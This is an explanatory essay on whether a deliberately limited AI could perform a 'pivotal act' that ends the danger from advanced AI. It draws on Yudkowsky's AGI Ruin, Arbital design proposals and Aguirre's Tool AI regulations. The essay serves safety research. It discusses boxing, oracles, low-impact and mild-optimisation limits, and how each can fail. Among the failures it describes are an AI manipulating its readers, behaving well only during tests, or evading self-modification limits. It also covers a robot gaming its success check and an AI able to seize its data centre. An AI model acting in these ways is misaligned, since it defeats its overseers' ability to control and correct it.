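# Weak pivotal acts: could a limited, safer AI system do enough to end the danger from advanced AI?

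## The claim and the terms it depends on

A weak pivotal act is a hypothetical action in which an AI too weak to cause a catastrophe stops anyone from later building an AI that destroys humanity. The idea matters to people who expect companies or governments to build AI far more capable than humans and who doubt that anyone will know how to control it. If such an act existed, nobody would have to solve the control problem first, because the weak AI would end the danger or at least hold it off until the problem was solved.

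Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that no such act exists. His essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and point 7 ends with "There are no pivotal weak acts." Yudkowsky accepts that weak AI can be useful and that a very strong system could in principle end the danger, but he thinks any system able to end it could also kill everyone if its goals were wrong.

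One good counterexample would refute this denial, and much of the later debate consists of people proposing candidates. The denial is also a little narrower than it sounds, because Yudkowsky's preface to the same essay limits the whole list to what people can manage in time and on the first attempt that counts, and makes no claim about what is impossible in principle.

### What counts as pivotal

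Yudkowsky's term "pivotal act" dates from 2015, when it appeared on Arbital, a website where he set out many of his ideas about AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines such acts as actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later", a timescale meant to show that the whole future is at stake. In the dispute over weak AI, the relevant acts are those that keep anyone from building an AI that destroys humanity. The word "pivotal" once covered world-ending events too, but by late 2021 researchers had narrowed it to beneficial acts because they kept needing a precise word for those alone.

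The definition is deliberately strict. When a critic shows that a project would not save the world, as its proposer claimed, the proposer will be tempted to answer that it is still *relevant*, and almost anything can be made relevant through a series of possible effects. Arbital gives the example of a researcher who takes a grant for AI safety and writes about driverless vehicles putting truckers out of work, a paper he knows he can finish. He could argue that unemployment might slow growth, that slow growth might make countries more hostile, and that hostile countries might find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step may be right, but the paper would still be only one small influence among thousands on how friendly nations are towards each other.

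A pivotal act has to change the situation by itself. Imagine a sealed machine that can only search for proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A checker confirms each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This machine would be about as safe as an AI can be. It might help mathematics, which might help AI research, but nobody has named a theorem whose provability would save the world, so the machine doesn't meet this requirement.

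Using an AI to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as computer programs at 10,000 times normal speed would count as pivotal, even though the researchers might still fail to make advanced AI safe. One day outside would give them about 27 years of thinking. It would count because no other such researchers would exist, and they would have decades or centuries to work unhurried while everyone else worked at ordinary speed.

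Arbital also compares the development of AI to dealing cards from a deck. Most cards are ordinary AI products, and a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences (AIs far beyond human ability). A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is the end of humanity, and dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. A card that made the dealer 1% slower would hardly matter.

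Curing cancer does not count as a pivotal act because it would save an enormous number of people but leave the danger from advanced AI in place. Proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not count for the same reason. Arbital treats a unified world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology as a borderline case, and several proposals for limited AI aim at something of this kind.

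*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), a forum post, objects to how many people now use the term for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for the time gained. In the commenter's example, a six-year delay is enough if some other project is certain to succeed within that time.

Another commenter disliked the whole frame. He argued that it divides a continuous range of actions into two categories and encourages people to look for heroic acts, whereas a nuclear power plant becomes safe through many layers of precaution. This is a fair complaint about how to plan, but it leaves open whether small measures against AI catastrophe add up to enough. The strict definition is useful because people who use it have to address that question and can't present one contribution as the whole solution.

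### Alignment, passive safety and the acute risk period

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its builders intend, including in situations unlike those in its training. In this argument, the standard for alignment is low. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept a system that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not ask for proofs of safety or perfect agreement with human values, and he still thought current methods were far from meeting even this standard.

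A system is passively safe if it lacks the ability to cause a global catastrophe, whatever its goals. Arbital's examples include Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Yudkowsky contrasts such systems with a nuclear reactor core, which avoids meltdown only while people maintain the features that keep it stable. Passive safety is attractive because a system's builders can get its alignment badly wrong and still be able to try again.

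The acute risk period is the time during which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, could bring about an existential catastrophe. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good future to the need to end this period. Humanity first needs a stable period in which to work out what it wants in the long run. It cannot have one while disaster threatens and every decision is rushed, so the acute risk has to end first. MIRI expected that ending it would take some new technology. A pivotal act is whatever ends the acute risk period, and it can leave the larger questions about the future for later.

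### Four conditions on a single act

Point 7 puts several requirements into one long sentence. Separated, they come to four:

1. The AI is passively safe.
2. The act is sufficient. It really does keep later builders from destroying the world, including a rival laboratory six months behind and an open-source group that arrives a year later.
3. People cannot already do it without the AI.
4. The act needs that AI, so that the missing ingredient is something the AI supplies and not, for example, political will.

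Plenty of proposals meet some of these. Yudkowsky's claim is that none meets all of them.

A story from a written debate between Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky in September 2021 illustrates each condition. Ngo, an AI researcher who was the more hopeful of the two, had asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing anyone. In reply, Yudkowsky imagined aliens who will hand over an aligned superintelligence to anyone who sends them a computer-checkable proof of the ABC Conjecture, a problem in number theory that he took to be only mildly out of human reach. He said there would then be a plausible though uncertain way to save the world. Builders could train a shallow system on huge numbers of proof patterns and rely on its memory and depth of search to find the proof, without its ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. The story meets every condition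 because the prover is harmless, the proof ends the danger, mathematicians have not found it, and the aliens will accept nothing else.

Each of three changes to the story would make the problem easy, or no longer about AI. Without the aliens, the harmless machine would still prove a hard theorem but save nobody, so it would count as a solution only if the act did not have to be sufficient. If the aliens demanded a feat of engineering that only a dangerously capable AI could perform, and the AI did not have to be passively safe, it would be easy to name a system that could do it, but someone would have to align that system. If a mathematician already had the proof, she could send it without any AI. Yudkowsky said much the same of the real world, that if ending the danger took no superintelligence, "we could go do that thing right now".

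The requirement that the act *need* the AI is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the aliens asked for a treaty signed by every government on Earth. Governments have not managed one because they do not agree. An AI could translate at the talks, but so could human interpreters. If this treaty counted as a weak pivotal act, so would any success that happened to involve a harmless program.

### From open problem to flat denial

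Seven years before *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky and his colleagues were starting to write more hopefully about limited AI. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* listed it as an "open problem" to design an AI with restrictions that made it much safer but left it able to prevent catastrophe. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent* already described the difficulty. Many safety proposals restrict the AI so severely that it can no longer do anything that matters, while proposals ambitious enough to matter run into all the usual safety problems, especially when the AI must work in the open world. Yudkowsky and his colleagues saw this as a reason to look harder, and in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) reported that MIRI and related organisations had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on parts of the problem.

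They had in mind a Task AGI, a generally intelligent system that carries out bounded orders from people and pursues no open-ended goals of its own. Its opposite is a "sovereign", which carries out its own long-term plans. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons to expect a Task AGI to be easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before and during a job. Its jobs come to an end, so it needs only as much power as they require. And describing how to do one job safely should be simpler than describing everything people value. But by early 2017 Yudkowsky had noted, in *Limited AGI*, that greater power helps with nearly every task, so designers would have to remove the incentive to seek it from many different places.

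By the end of 2017 this had become MIRI's main picture of success. MIRI hoped that a careful project, well ahead of its rivals, would build a "minimal aligned AGI" and use it to automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, enough to end the acute risk period. "Minimal" described the system's abilities, and MIRI later added a note asking readers not to take it as "minimally aligned". A commenter on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) recalled that MIRI deliberately switched to this plan from designing a sovereign around 2016. He was unsure of the date, but it is consistent with the documents.

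Then came the 2022 list, with its statement that "nothing like that exists". The reversal is real, though smaller than it looks. Arbital had asked for an AI that was *much safer*, while point 7 denies that a *passively safe* one would be enough, and a system could easily be much safer than a sovereign and still kill everyone if its alignment failed. The list also continues to call for a pivotal act by an aligned and powerful AI. What Yudkowsky gave up was the hope that weakness could stand in for alignment. (MIRI has since turned to arguing for an international halt to the development of such systems.)

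### Why a Task AGI is not a weak AI

Readers often confuse the limited system of 2017 with the weak system of 2022, largely because of the word "limited". A Task AGI is limited in the scope of its orders but may be enormously capable in carrying them out. In Arbital's example, the AI that uploads fifty researchers is forbidden to model human minds in any detail, yet it can build and deploy molecular nanotechnology. Arbital says that choosing a Task AGI over a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Neither description would fit the problem of making a very weak system safe.

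The same two ideas appear separately in the comments on *Bounded AI might be viable*, a forum post about deliberately restricted systems. One comment treats the project as a way to achieve a pivotal act using corrigible agents, meaning AIs that let people correct them or switch them off. Another explains that the systems are too weak to need full corrigibility. These are different research programmes, and evidence that one is feasible does little to show that the other is.

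They differ in what happens if the system's goals turn out to be wrong. If the project just fails, the system is weak in the sense of point 7. If everyone dies, so that safety depends on good alignment work, it is a strong system with few tasks, and Yudkowsky can accept it as a candidate for a pivotal act without retracting anything he said.

There are four main positions on whether a limited system could be enough. Yudkowsky holds that any system strong enough to end the danger is strong enough to pose it. Others would build a narrow system, excellent at one subject and poor at most others, and give it a single large task. A third group would use limited AI to speed up alignment research, as Ngo suggested in 2021; Yudkowsky replied that this would require more dangerous abilities than an engineering task would. Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes point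 7 and agrees with it, but thinks humanity could reach safety through many acts by many people and institutions, without a single decisive one. The four positions differ on whether a system can excel at one thing without being generally capable, whether people could check an AI's output before using it, whether a large task can be split into small checkable pieces, and how much less safe a system becomes as it gets strong enough.

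## Ways in which an AI system can be weak

An AI can be weak in at least eight respects, and people who argue about weak pivotal acts often have different ones in mind. A chess program can beat every person at chess but do nothing else. A chatbot may answer questions on any subject but be unable to act on its answers. A trading program may buy and sell all day without human approval, though it can analyze only prices. All three are weak, but ranking them would make little sense, and the reason one is safe may not apply to the others.

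To be passively safe, a system needs weaknesses that together rule out every way it could cause a catastrophe. Most familiarly, it could form a plan against people and carry it out. It could also persuade people to act for it, or build a stronger AI that shares its goals. Even without a hostile plan, it might do the job people gave it by means that destroy everything else, or produce knowledge that somebody then misuses. No single weakness prevents all of these unless it makes the system useless.

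### Breadth and skill

Breadth is the range of subjects in which a system is competent. A system that knows only protein chemistry can't carry out a plan that requires breaking into computers or winning over officials. But competence in a single subject may be dangerous by itself. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prohibit smarter-than-human general AI and encourage more limited tools. Yet he would regulate an expert virology system more strictly than other tools, even if it were narrow and took no actions of its own.

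Making an AI system narrow also limits it more than one might expect, because many jobs that sound narrow require wide knowledge. Aguirre gives the example of driving, which fairly small AI systems can do fairly reliably, but they need extensive understanding of the world to become reliable enough to be safe.

Skill is how well a system performs in its best subject. A system that never exceeds human experts is unlikely to invent a weapon or strategy they can't understand, and they have a fair chance of spotting its mistakes and tricks. Many copies of it can still do harm. Aguirre points out that people can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, and run it faster by adding computers.

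Low skill is the hardest weakness to combine with a pivotal act. The act must be one that people can't perform without the AI, so a system that is no more skilled than people at anything could help only by working faster than they do or by running as many copies.

### Goals, autonomy and length of task

Goal-directed reasoning and autonomy often go together, but a system can have one without the other. A chess engine that only recommends moves reasons about their consequences but takes no action. A thermostat does no reasoning, yet it switches the heating on and off all day without anyone's approval.

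A system that needs approval for every action can't act before its operators have a chance to object. They may still approve a bad plan, because the system misled them or because nobody saw the flaw. They may also be tempted to misuse the system, which Arbital lists as the obvious disadvantage of a Task AGI. Taking away goal-directed reasoning prevents more kinds of failure, since a system that doesn't predict consequences can't choose a harmless-looking step for what it will lead to later. But it also makes the system less useful, because inventing a machine that nobody has built requires choosing steps for their consequences, and people must do this if the AI doesn't.

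Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a discussion with Yudkowsky on Arbital that a system which waits for human instructions at every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. People would need AI advice to make some of these decisions, and the advising systems would in turn need human decisions, so the human effort might grow exponentially. He preferred a system that predicts what its user would say and consults the user only occasionally. Yudkowsky replied that getting a cautious AI to make a burrito safely was plausibly much easier than getting one to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. Both accepted that a less autonomous system needs more human labour, but they disagreed about how much that labour improves safety.

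A system may be unable to complete long tasks because its errors accumulate. Aguirre calculates that a job of 20 steps, all of which must go right, needs about 97% reliability at each step for an even chance of success. A job of 200 steps would need about 99.7%, if nobody corrects mistakes along the way. A system that can't stay on task for more than an hour can't run a scheme that takes months. It could still do damage in one short task, and a person or an ordinary program could string many short tasks together. Its builders couldn't use it for long projects that can't be split into short tasks, which may include much original research.

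### Knowledge of people and of itself

A system that can't model human minds can't set out to deceive or manipulate anyone. This is the idea behind the behaviorist genie, which Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines as an AI whose builders have kept it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for what Arbital calls a Task AGI, and the behaviorists were psychologists who avoided talking about the inner details of the mind. A behaviorist genie could still be extremely good with physical objects and technology.

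Arbital gives four dangers that the limit might reduce:

- mindcrime, which means simulating a person in so much detail that the simulation is itself a conscious being that the AI could harm;
- deceiving or manipulating the programmers;
- recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly designs better versions of itself;
- modelling distant, hostile superintelligences.

Self-improvement is on the list because AI systems count as minds too. The limit helps much less with accidents and badly specified goals, and according to Arbital, builders would still have to solve most of the problems of making a genie safe and correctable. So a behaviorist genie, like other Task AGIs, is limited but not weak in the sense of point 7. It would also be of little use for alignment research, because the limit blocks several obvious ways of working on human values and on AI. Supporters instead have in mind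 tasks such as uploading researchers.

A limit on modeling humans would be difficult to enforce. The AI or its monitors would have to notice every attempt to model a human or anything that people partly affect, which includes much of what is on Earth. Staff could instead approve each new subject before the AI thought about it. This might work for a slow system, but probably not in the case Arbital considers, where the AI needs approval for a new human-related subject every second.

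A commenter doubted that the idea was worth pursuing yet. The commenter wrote that it would be shocking if developers accepted such a large loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety. The commenter also argued that if people could control an AI only until it started thinking about people, this would be a sign of some deep fault likely to cause trouble elsewhere. The second objection is a good reason not to depend on the AI's ignorance of people, but builders could still add that ignorance to a system they already have other reasons to trust.

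An AI system can also be weak in its knowledge of its own situation. A system that doesn't know it is an AI, or can't tell a test from real use, can't choose to behave well only during tests. If it has bad goals, it will probably show them. Keeping a system ignorant of its situation would make it worse at finding its own mistakes and at research on AI. It would also take deliberate effort. Aguirre judged that the general AI systems of mid-2024 were below human level at reasoning about themselves and their circumstances, and he gave a 70% chance that more of the same training would close the gap.

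### Ability to change itself

If a system can't change itself, its builders have some reason to expect that it will be about as capable in use as it was in testing. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a design based on this limit. The builders run algorithms they understand on a very large cluster of computers, and they continuously monitor the AI's processes and the problems it is working on. In Arbital's hypothetical example, such a system works out how proteins fold and builds nanotechnology.

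Preventing a system from redesigning itself would make several alignment problems much simpler, because the builders would not have to ensure that good behaviour survived each round of self-improvement. But a system that can build nanotechnology is dangerous even without self-improvement if its goals are wrong. The builders would also give up any ability the system could have gained by improving itself. Nobody knows how much that is, so nobody knows whether such a project could become capable of a pivotal act before a less careful rival did.

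The AI might also find a way around the limit. People can't redesign their brains to do arithmetic faster, so they built calculators. An AI that can't edit its own code might similarly build something outside itself that thinks the way it would prefer to. Constant supervision might miss some cases of this.

One commenter saw no meaningful difference between an AI that modifies itself and AI tools that help engineers design better AI. The commenter argued that if people can control this year's systems, letting those systems help design next year's adds little difficulty. The reply was that AI would probably help much more with making systems stronger than with making them controllable, so control would fall behind. If that is right, the limit has to cover AI research as well as self-modification, which rules out more useful work.

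Today's language models only partly fit the design. Engineers understand the procedure that trains them, but Aguirre describes the result as mostly an enormous set of inscrutable numbers. The design requires known algorithms so that people can follow what the AI is thinking, and understanding the training procedure doesn't let them do that.

### Channels to the world

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, possibly from a restricted set. According to Arbital's *Oracle*, people often assume it is also boxed, meaning it has very few ways of affecting anything outside its computer. The two limits are separate, since an oracle could have access to the internet for research and a boxed AI could do something other than answer questions.

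A good box keeps a system from moving money or operating machines, but it does not protect the people who read the system's answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates oracles as safer than general AIs but still not very safe, because people could fall into traps, be manipulated or come to depend on them. Some designs try to protect readers too. An oracle might choose each answer as if nobody would read it, which removes its reason to influence readers, or its builders might allow it only very short answers.

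Arbital's *Boxed AI* describes the central difficulty as finding a channel that the AI can't use to manipulate its operators but that carries information important enough to be pivotal. The sealed theorem-proving machine has a safe channel but nothing pivotal to send through it. A detailed design for a new technology might well be pivotal, but building from it would give the AI's output a large effect on the world, and the box would then protect people only to the extent that they could check the design.

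### How hard it searches

Yudkowsky usually illustrates a Task AGI with an order to paint cars pink. An AI that searches without limit for the best way to paint one car might seize enormous resources to become slightly more certain that the car is pink. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI that paints the car and stops, because it isn't trying that hard. Limiting the AI's effort in this way prevents a powerful search from reaching extreme solutions that exploit a small flaw in its instructions.

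Even quite weak systems find such flaws. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, an alignment researcher passed on a story from Chelsea Finn, who works on robot learning. Her team showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to achieve what it recognised as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside. The team seems to have solved the problem by giving the robot data on the position of its joints. They could see the failure and try again, but the builders of a much stronger system might not be able to.

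Telling the AI to accept any plan that is good enough isn't sufficient, because a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also passes a 95% threshold, and so may a plan to build a second AI that searches as hard as it can. Jessica Taylor's proposed quantilizer avoids some of this by picking at random from, say, the top 1% of outcomes, which gives it no reason to aim more precisely. Arbital notes that if good long-run outcomes are very unlikely as things stand, a quantilizer would probably fall short of them. This drawback matters a great deal here because anyone who wants a pivotal act believes that such outcomes are unlikely.

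A related limit applies to the AI's effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the goal

U = u − μR

where *u* is its score for the job, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. The score has an upper bound, so the AI can't make up for a huge impact by doing the job a little better. To measure R, they compare the world with one in which the AI never came on. They suggest tracking millions or even billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange, in the hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them.

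The AI might still pursue low impact in perverse ways. Yudkowsky worries that it could alter people's brains so that nobody notices the pink cars. He would therefore combine low impact with mild search, so that the AI doesn't try too hard to minimise its impact, too.

A low-impact AI is poorly suited to a pivotal act, because such an act changes the course of history and the AI is designed to avoid doing that. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that their limit seems to rule out anything significant, and they propose specific exceptions for effects that the users want. But an exception large enough for a pivotal act would remove most of the protection, and safety would then depend on how well the builders had written the exception.

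### Limits that do not follow imagined boundaries

All these limits assume that builders can hold back one ability without affecting another. Yudkowsky warned in 2017 that this is harder than it looks. A general AI thinks about both cars and planes using more general machinery, not a separate module for each, so builders can't simply make it good at one and bad at the other.

He made the same complaint about people who want to limit an AI's ambitions by removing its "drive" or "emotion". They are probably picturing something like a human being. An AI that chooses whatever action best serves its goal has no separate drive to remove, because it seeks power only as a means to that goal. Builders would need to understand the AI's internal processes, and where these naturally divide, to know which limits are easy to impose. Where they find such a division, Yudkowsky would have them prevent the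 AI from running a dangerous search at all, so that they don't have to trust its results.

His argument makes some limits look more promising than others. Builders can keep a system off the internet without knowing how it thinks, but they would have to know a great deal about how it thinks to keep it from understanding people, and current methods don't provide that knowledge.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

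Aguirre reduces the problem to three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks the danger is greatest when all three are high, a combination that in 2025 he considered unique to humans. He calls systems without this combination Tool AI. He does not claim that Tool AI is harmless, but likens it to a chainsaw and systems high in all three properties to a pet tiger.

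His proposed regulations get stricter the more properties a system is strong in. A system strong in one could be trained without conditions. If a system was strong in two, its developer would have to register it before training and make a case for its safety, with independent audits, before release. If it was strong in all three, the developer would need government approval before training and would have to guarantee bounded risk, with an off-switch that nobody could remove. He would ban any system that used more than 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 per second in use until countries agreed to lift the cap.

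Counting strengths is a simple but rough guide to danger. Aguirre gives MuZero, a program that learns to play games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence, so his rules would put it in the same tier as a highly capable language model that knows most of science. The three properties also leave out much of what matters in the designs above, such as whether a system understands people or how hard it searches.

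He recognizes that the properties are hard to separate, because pushing hard on any one tends to raise the others. He thinks it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous, so he counts a system as autonomous if people could easily *make* it carry out long tasks without much oversight. Many question-answering systems meet that test, because adding one piece of software would turn them into agents.

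In Aguirre's plan, governments use law and control of computing hardware to keep dangerous AI from being built, and Tool AI supplies the benefits of AI in the meantime. The tools may help people govern, but they don't have to end the danger by themselves, so Aguirre is not claiming that weak AI can perform a pivotal act.

### What anyone can measure

Skill and breadth are the best-measured dimensions, because examiners can set questions and mark the answers, and AI systems have not stayed weak on either. GPT-4 scored near random guessing on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but o1-preview reached expert level in 2024. According to Aguirre, OpenAI's o3 was reportedly solving 25% of FrontierMath, a set of problems meant to challenge elite mathematicians, by March 2025. He described autonomy, including long-range planning, as still lagging behind at that time, but companies were already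 putting vast resources into it, and his description no longer holds.

Task length can be measured by the time a skilled person would need, although a test can't measure performance on tasks longer than the ones it contains. Awareness of being tested is much harder to measure, because a system that recognises a test may not reveal this. Engineers can count the bits that leave a boxed system, but a one-word answer to "Is this design safe?" may matter more than a long report. When Arbital described mild optimization, researchers didn't even have a good toy problem for studying limits on search effort, because the machine learning systems of the time could hardly display the failures that mild optimization is meant to prevent.

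Regulators could instead judge a system by the amount of computing that went into it, as Aguirre proposes, but this is only a rough proxy for ability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person, used about one hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. A cap on computing may therefore stop the most general systems but let through a narrow one with a dangerous skill.

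| Dimension held back | Danger removed | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of subjects | Plans that need skills from several fields | Jobs that draw on wide knowledge |
| Skill within a subject | Weapons and strategies beyond experts' understanding | Anything people can't already do, except through speed or numbers |
| Goal-directedness and autonomy | Hidden plans, and action before anyone can object | Invention and engineering without constant human decisions |
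| Length of task | Schemes that take weeks or months | Long projects that people can't break up |
| Knowledge of people and of itself | Deliberate manipulation, and good behaviour only during tests | Research on human values, alignment and AI |
| Ability to change itself | Growth beyond the abilities that builders tested | Gains from self-improvement, and perhaps the lead over rivals |
| Channels to the world | Direct control of money, machines and networks | Practical work, and detailed designs if answers must be short |
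| How hard it searches | Extreme solutions that exploit flaws in instructions | Rare solutions, possibly including pivotal ones |

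## The case that no weak pivotal act exists

Every way of weakening an AI also makes it less useful. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI weak enough to be harmless can no longer do anything that would end the danger, and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger take much the same view. He spreads the argument over points 5, 6, 7, 9 and 11 of *AGI Ruin*. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Soon after one group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, other groups will be able to as well, and one of them will do it unless something prevents them.
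2. A weak, safe AI does not prevent them just by existing. Somebody has to use it to stop them all.
3. Those groups want to carry on, and they are about as capable as anyone who might try to stop them, so people can't do it unaided.
4. The AI must therefore supply abilities that people lack, and apply them to a very large act that nobody can rehearse.
5. An AI with such abilities could cause a catastrophe if its goals were wrong.
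6. So no AI that is safe because of its weakness can perform an act that ends the danger and that people could not perform without it.

Yudkowsky supported the first premise with a 2022 estimate that, within two years of the leading group becoming able to destroy the world, five other groups would be able to as well. He illustrates the second with a sponge, which is very safe but won't stop another company's lab from destroying the world six months later. The fifth premise is the hardest to establish, because chess programs already have abilities that people lack and they threaten nobody.

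Soares reaches a similar conclusion, starting from the same low standard of safety as Yudkowsky. He thinks that if a project's AGI meets that standard, the project has probably just kept it too weak to be very useful. If the AGI met the standard and could also end the acute risk period, he thinks the project would have solved most of the alignment problem.

### "Burn all GPUs" as a measure of power

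Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units), the chips on which companies train and run most large AI systems. He imagines an AI that builds microscopic machines to hunt them down. He offers this as a "mild overestimate" of how powerful an AI would have to be to stop others from destroying the world, not as a recommendation. He thinks it would be needlessly hard to do safely, because the machines would have to work in an extremely complicated open environment. He also chose it because he believes every known pivotal act is too far outside acceptable opinion to propose in public, and he wanted an example he could honestly disown.

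He uses the example to test other people's proposals, asking how each would help to align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. Many fail immediately, because the system they describe either couldn't do anything that powerful or, if it could, would no longer be easy to align.

The GPU test is a reasonable way to reject weak proposals quickly, but an overestimate can't show that nothing easier would be enough. Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on the overestimate being "mild", which he supports mainly by saying that any realistic way to stop half a dozen other AI builders also involves a dangerous level of ability. Critics dispute that this is true of every possible act. The example may even understate what is needed. A commenter pointed out that destroying all GPUs would not be pivotal by itself, because factories would make more. Another thought that any pivotal act would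 require the AI's owners to become something like a world government.

### The argument from opposition

Suppose that one AI laboratory wants to make all the others stop today. The others have guards, lawyers, backup copies and friendly governments. Their staff are about as clever as the first laboratory's, so they can probably counter whatever it tries. Yudkowsky argues that if the first laboratory turns to an AI for help, the AI must be able to do things the laboratory's own staff were not close to working out.

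One forum commenter took this further. A laboratory's AI would have to be able to defeat other laboratories' plans. The commenter argued that it should then also be able to defeat its owners' plans, because similar people made them. At a minimum, the commenter thought, it could take full control of the data centre in which it runs.

This is a good argument, though it overlooks some of the owners' advantages. They can watch the AI, withhold resources or switch it off, and they would be helping it act against rivals. A guided missile can destroy an enemy headquarters without threatening the officers who launch it. But the missile is safe for them because it can't plan, and it doesn't need to, since people already know how to aim it. The laboratory is looking for a way to win that no person has thought of. To find one, an AI would probably have to predict how capable opponents will respond,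 and it could use the same ability against its owners.

Bensinger argues that we should expect danger even from an AI that only writes plans. He thinks that if we chose at random among all the plans that would achieve some enormously difficult technical goal, such as running human minds as fast computer programs, carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone. Achieving such a goal usually takes enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes seizing resources and removing anyone who might interfere. None of this requires the AI to be malicious or self-aware.

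A trained AI does not choose plans at random. Bensinger accepts that the right machinery could select from a much narrower and safer set of plans, but he thinks current methods are on course to produce something closer to a random search than to a civilization of brilliant people. His argument therefore depends on how well training shapes the plans an AI proposes and on whether people could recognise a deadly plan before carrying it out.

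### The argument from training

AI systems often learn by failing a very large number of times. Those failures have almost no consequences in a board game, but Yudkowsky writes that "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs," because people will notice. Builders have to train the AI on harmless tasks that it can attempt many times, and then rely on its skill carrying over to one enormous act in the real world.

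If the AI's skill does not carry over that far, the act will fail. If it does, the builders have an AI that can perform huge tasks nobody trained it for, and they can't be sure what else it can do. Yudkowsky argues in point 8 that the best methods for solving the problems we want solved also solve problems we don't want solved. The builders also have to hope that the AI's good behaviour has carried over along with its skill, and they can't test that beforehand either. This is why Yudkowsky compares an AI engaged in a pivotal act to a reactor core.

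Soares thinks the danger begins with training. According to *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a summary he helped revise, he sees deep reasons why it would be dangerous to train an AI to do science that makes a real difference, including alignment research.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replied to point 11 by arguing that Yudkowsky is not considering the kind of system that people are likely to build. He expects the first AI systems with very large effects to train on smaller tasks that give quick feedback. Large projects would then combine these systems' abilities, involving many people at first and fewer over time. He also sees no need for a sudden leap from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually improves.

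Christiano's reply weakens the argument considerably. If every part of a project resembles something the AI systems have practised, none of them has to go straight from toy problems to nanotechnology. Whether a pivotal act can be divided into familiar parts is a separate question, and even if it can, the whole act would happen only once. Engineers have landed spacecraft on other planets after testing only the parts, but they didn't have to overcome the active opposition that a pivotal act might face.

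Gradual progress in AI might not make a weak pivotal act possible, either. One critic of *AGI Ruin* said that it relies on a hidden gulf between weak systems, which can't help, and strong ones, which kill everyone. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky replied that the argument works without the gulf, because AI can improve smoothly and still become dangerous before it can perform a pivotal act. According to the reply, the best way to argue otherwise is to name a pivotal act that an AI could perform before it became dangerous and that seems reasonably likely to work, even without proof.

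### Three candidates from online forums

Yudkowsky's example of an act that is safe but not sufficient is setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything. Others have proposed much more ambitious acts. To count as a weak pivotal act, a proposal has to satisfy all four conditions in point 7.

One forum user asked why tiny robots that eat only hostile AIs would not count as a weak pivotal act. The user thought other laboratories might like the robots, because they could then build any other AI without worrying about safety. The robots might well be sufficient if they worked, but the plan fails the condition of *passive safety* because, as someone replied, it depends on an aligned AI and would end in catastrophe if the AI were not aligned. Another objection was that the robots might change as they copied themselves and begin to eat other things. The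 user had taken "weak" to mean politically inoffensive, and accepted the correction.

The pseudonymous *Is this a Pivotal Weak Act?* (2024) suggests spreading metal-decomposing bacteria all over the world. It predicts that this would kill many people and does not recommend it, but calls the act weak because uncontacted tribes in the Amazon would barely notice. "Weak" here means that the act would leave some people alive, and the definition doesn't require an AI to be involved.

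Under Yudkowsky's definition, the bacteria would not count as a weak pivotal act. If people could make them without an AI, the act does not need one. If they could not, they would need an AI capable of designing organisms that transform the whole planet, and that AI would not be passively safe. Commenters doubted that such bacteria were possible, and one said that if they ate every metal, they would also consume elements that people need to live. Another pointed out that the plan amounts to the collapse of industrial society, which a large enough asteroid impact would also cause.

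The author also accuses Yudkowsky of treating the task of destroying *at least* all GPUs as if it were as hard as destroying *only* GPUs, when it is easier. This is a fair point about his measure of power, because much of the difficulty in his example comes from the precision it requires. But an imprecise act also destroys things people depend on, and a pivotal act is supposed to leave humanity better off.

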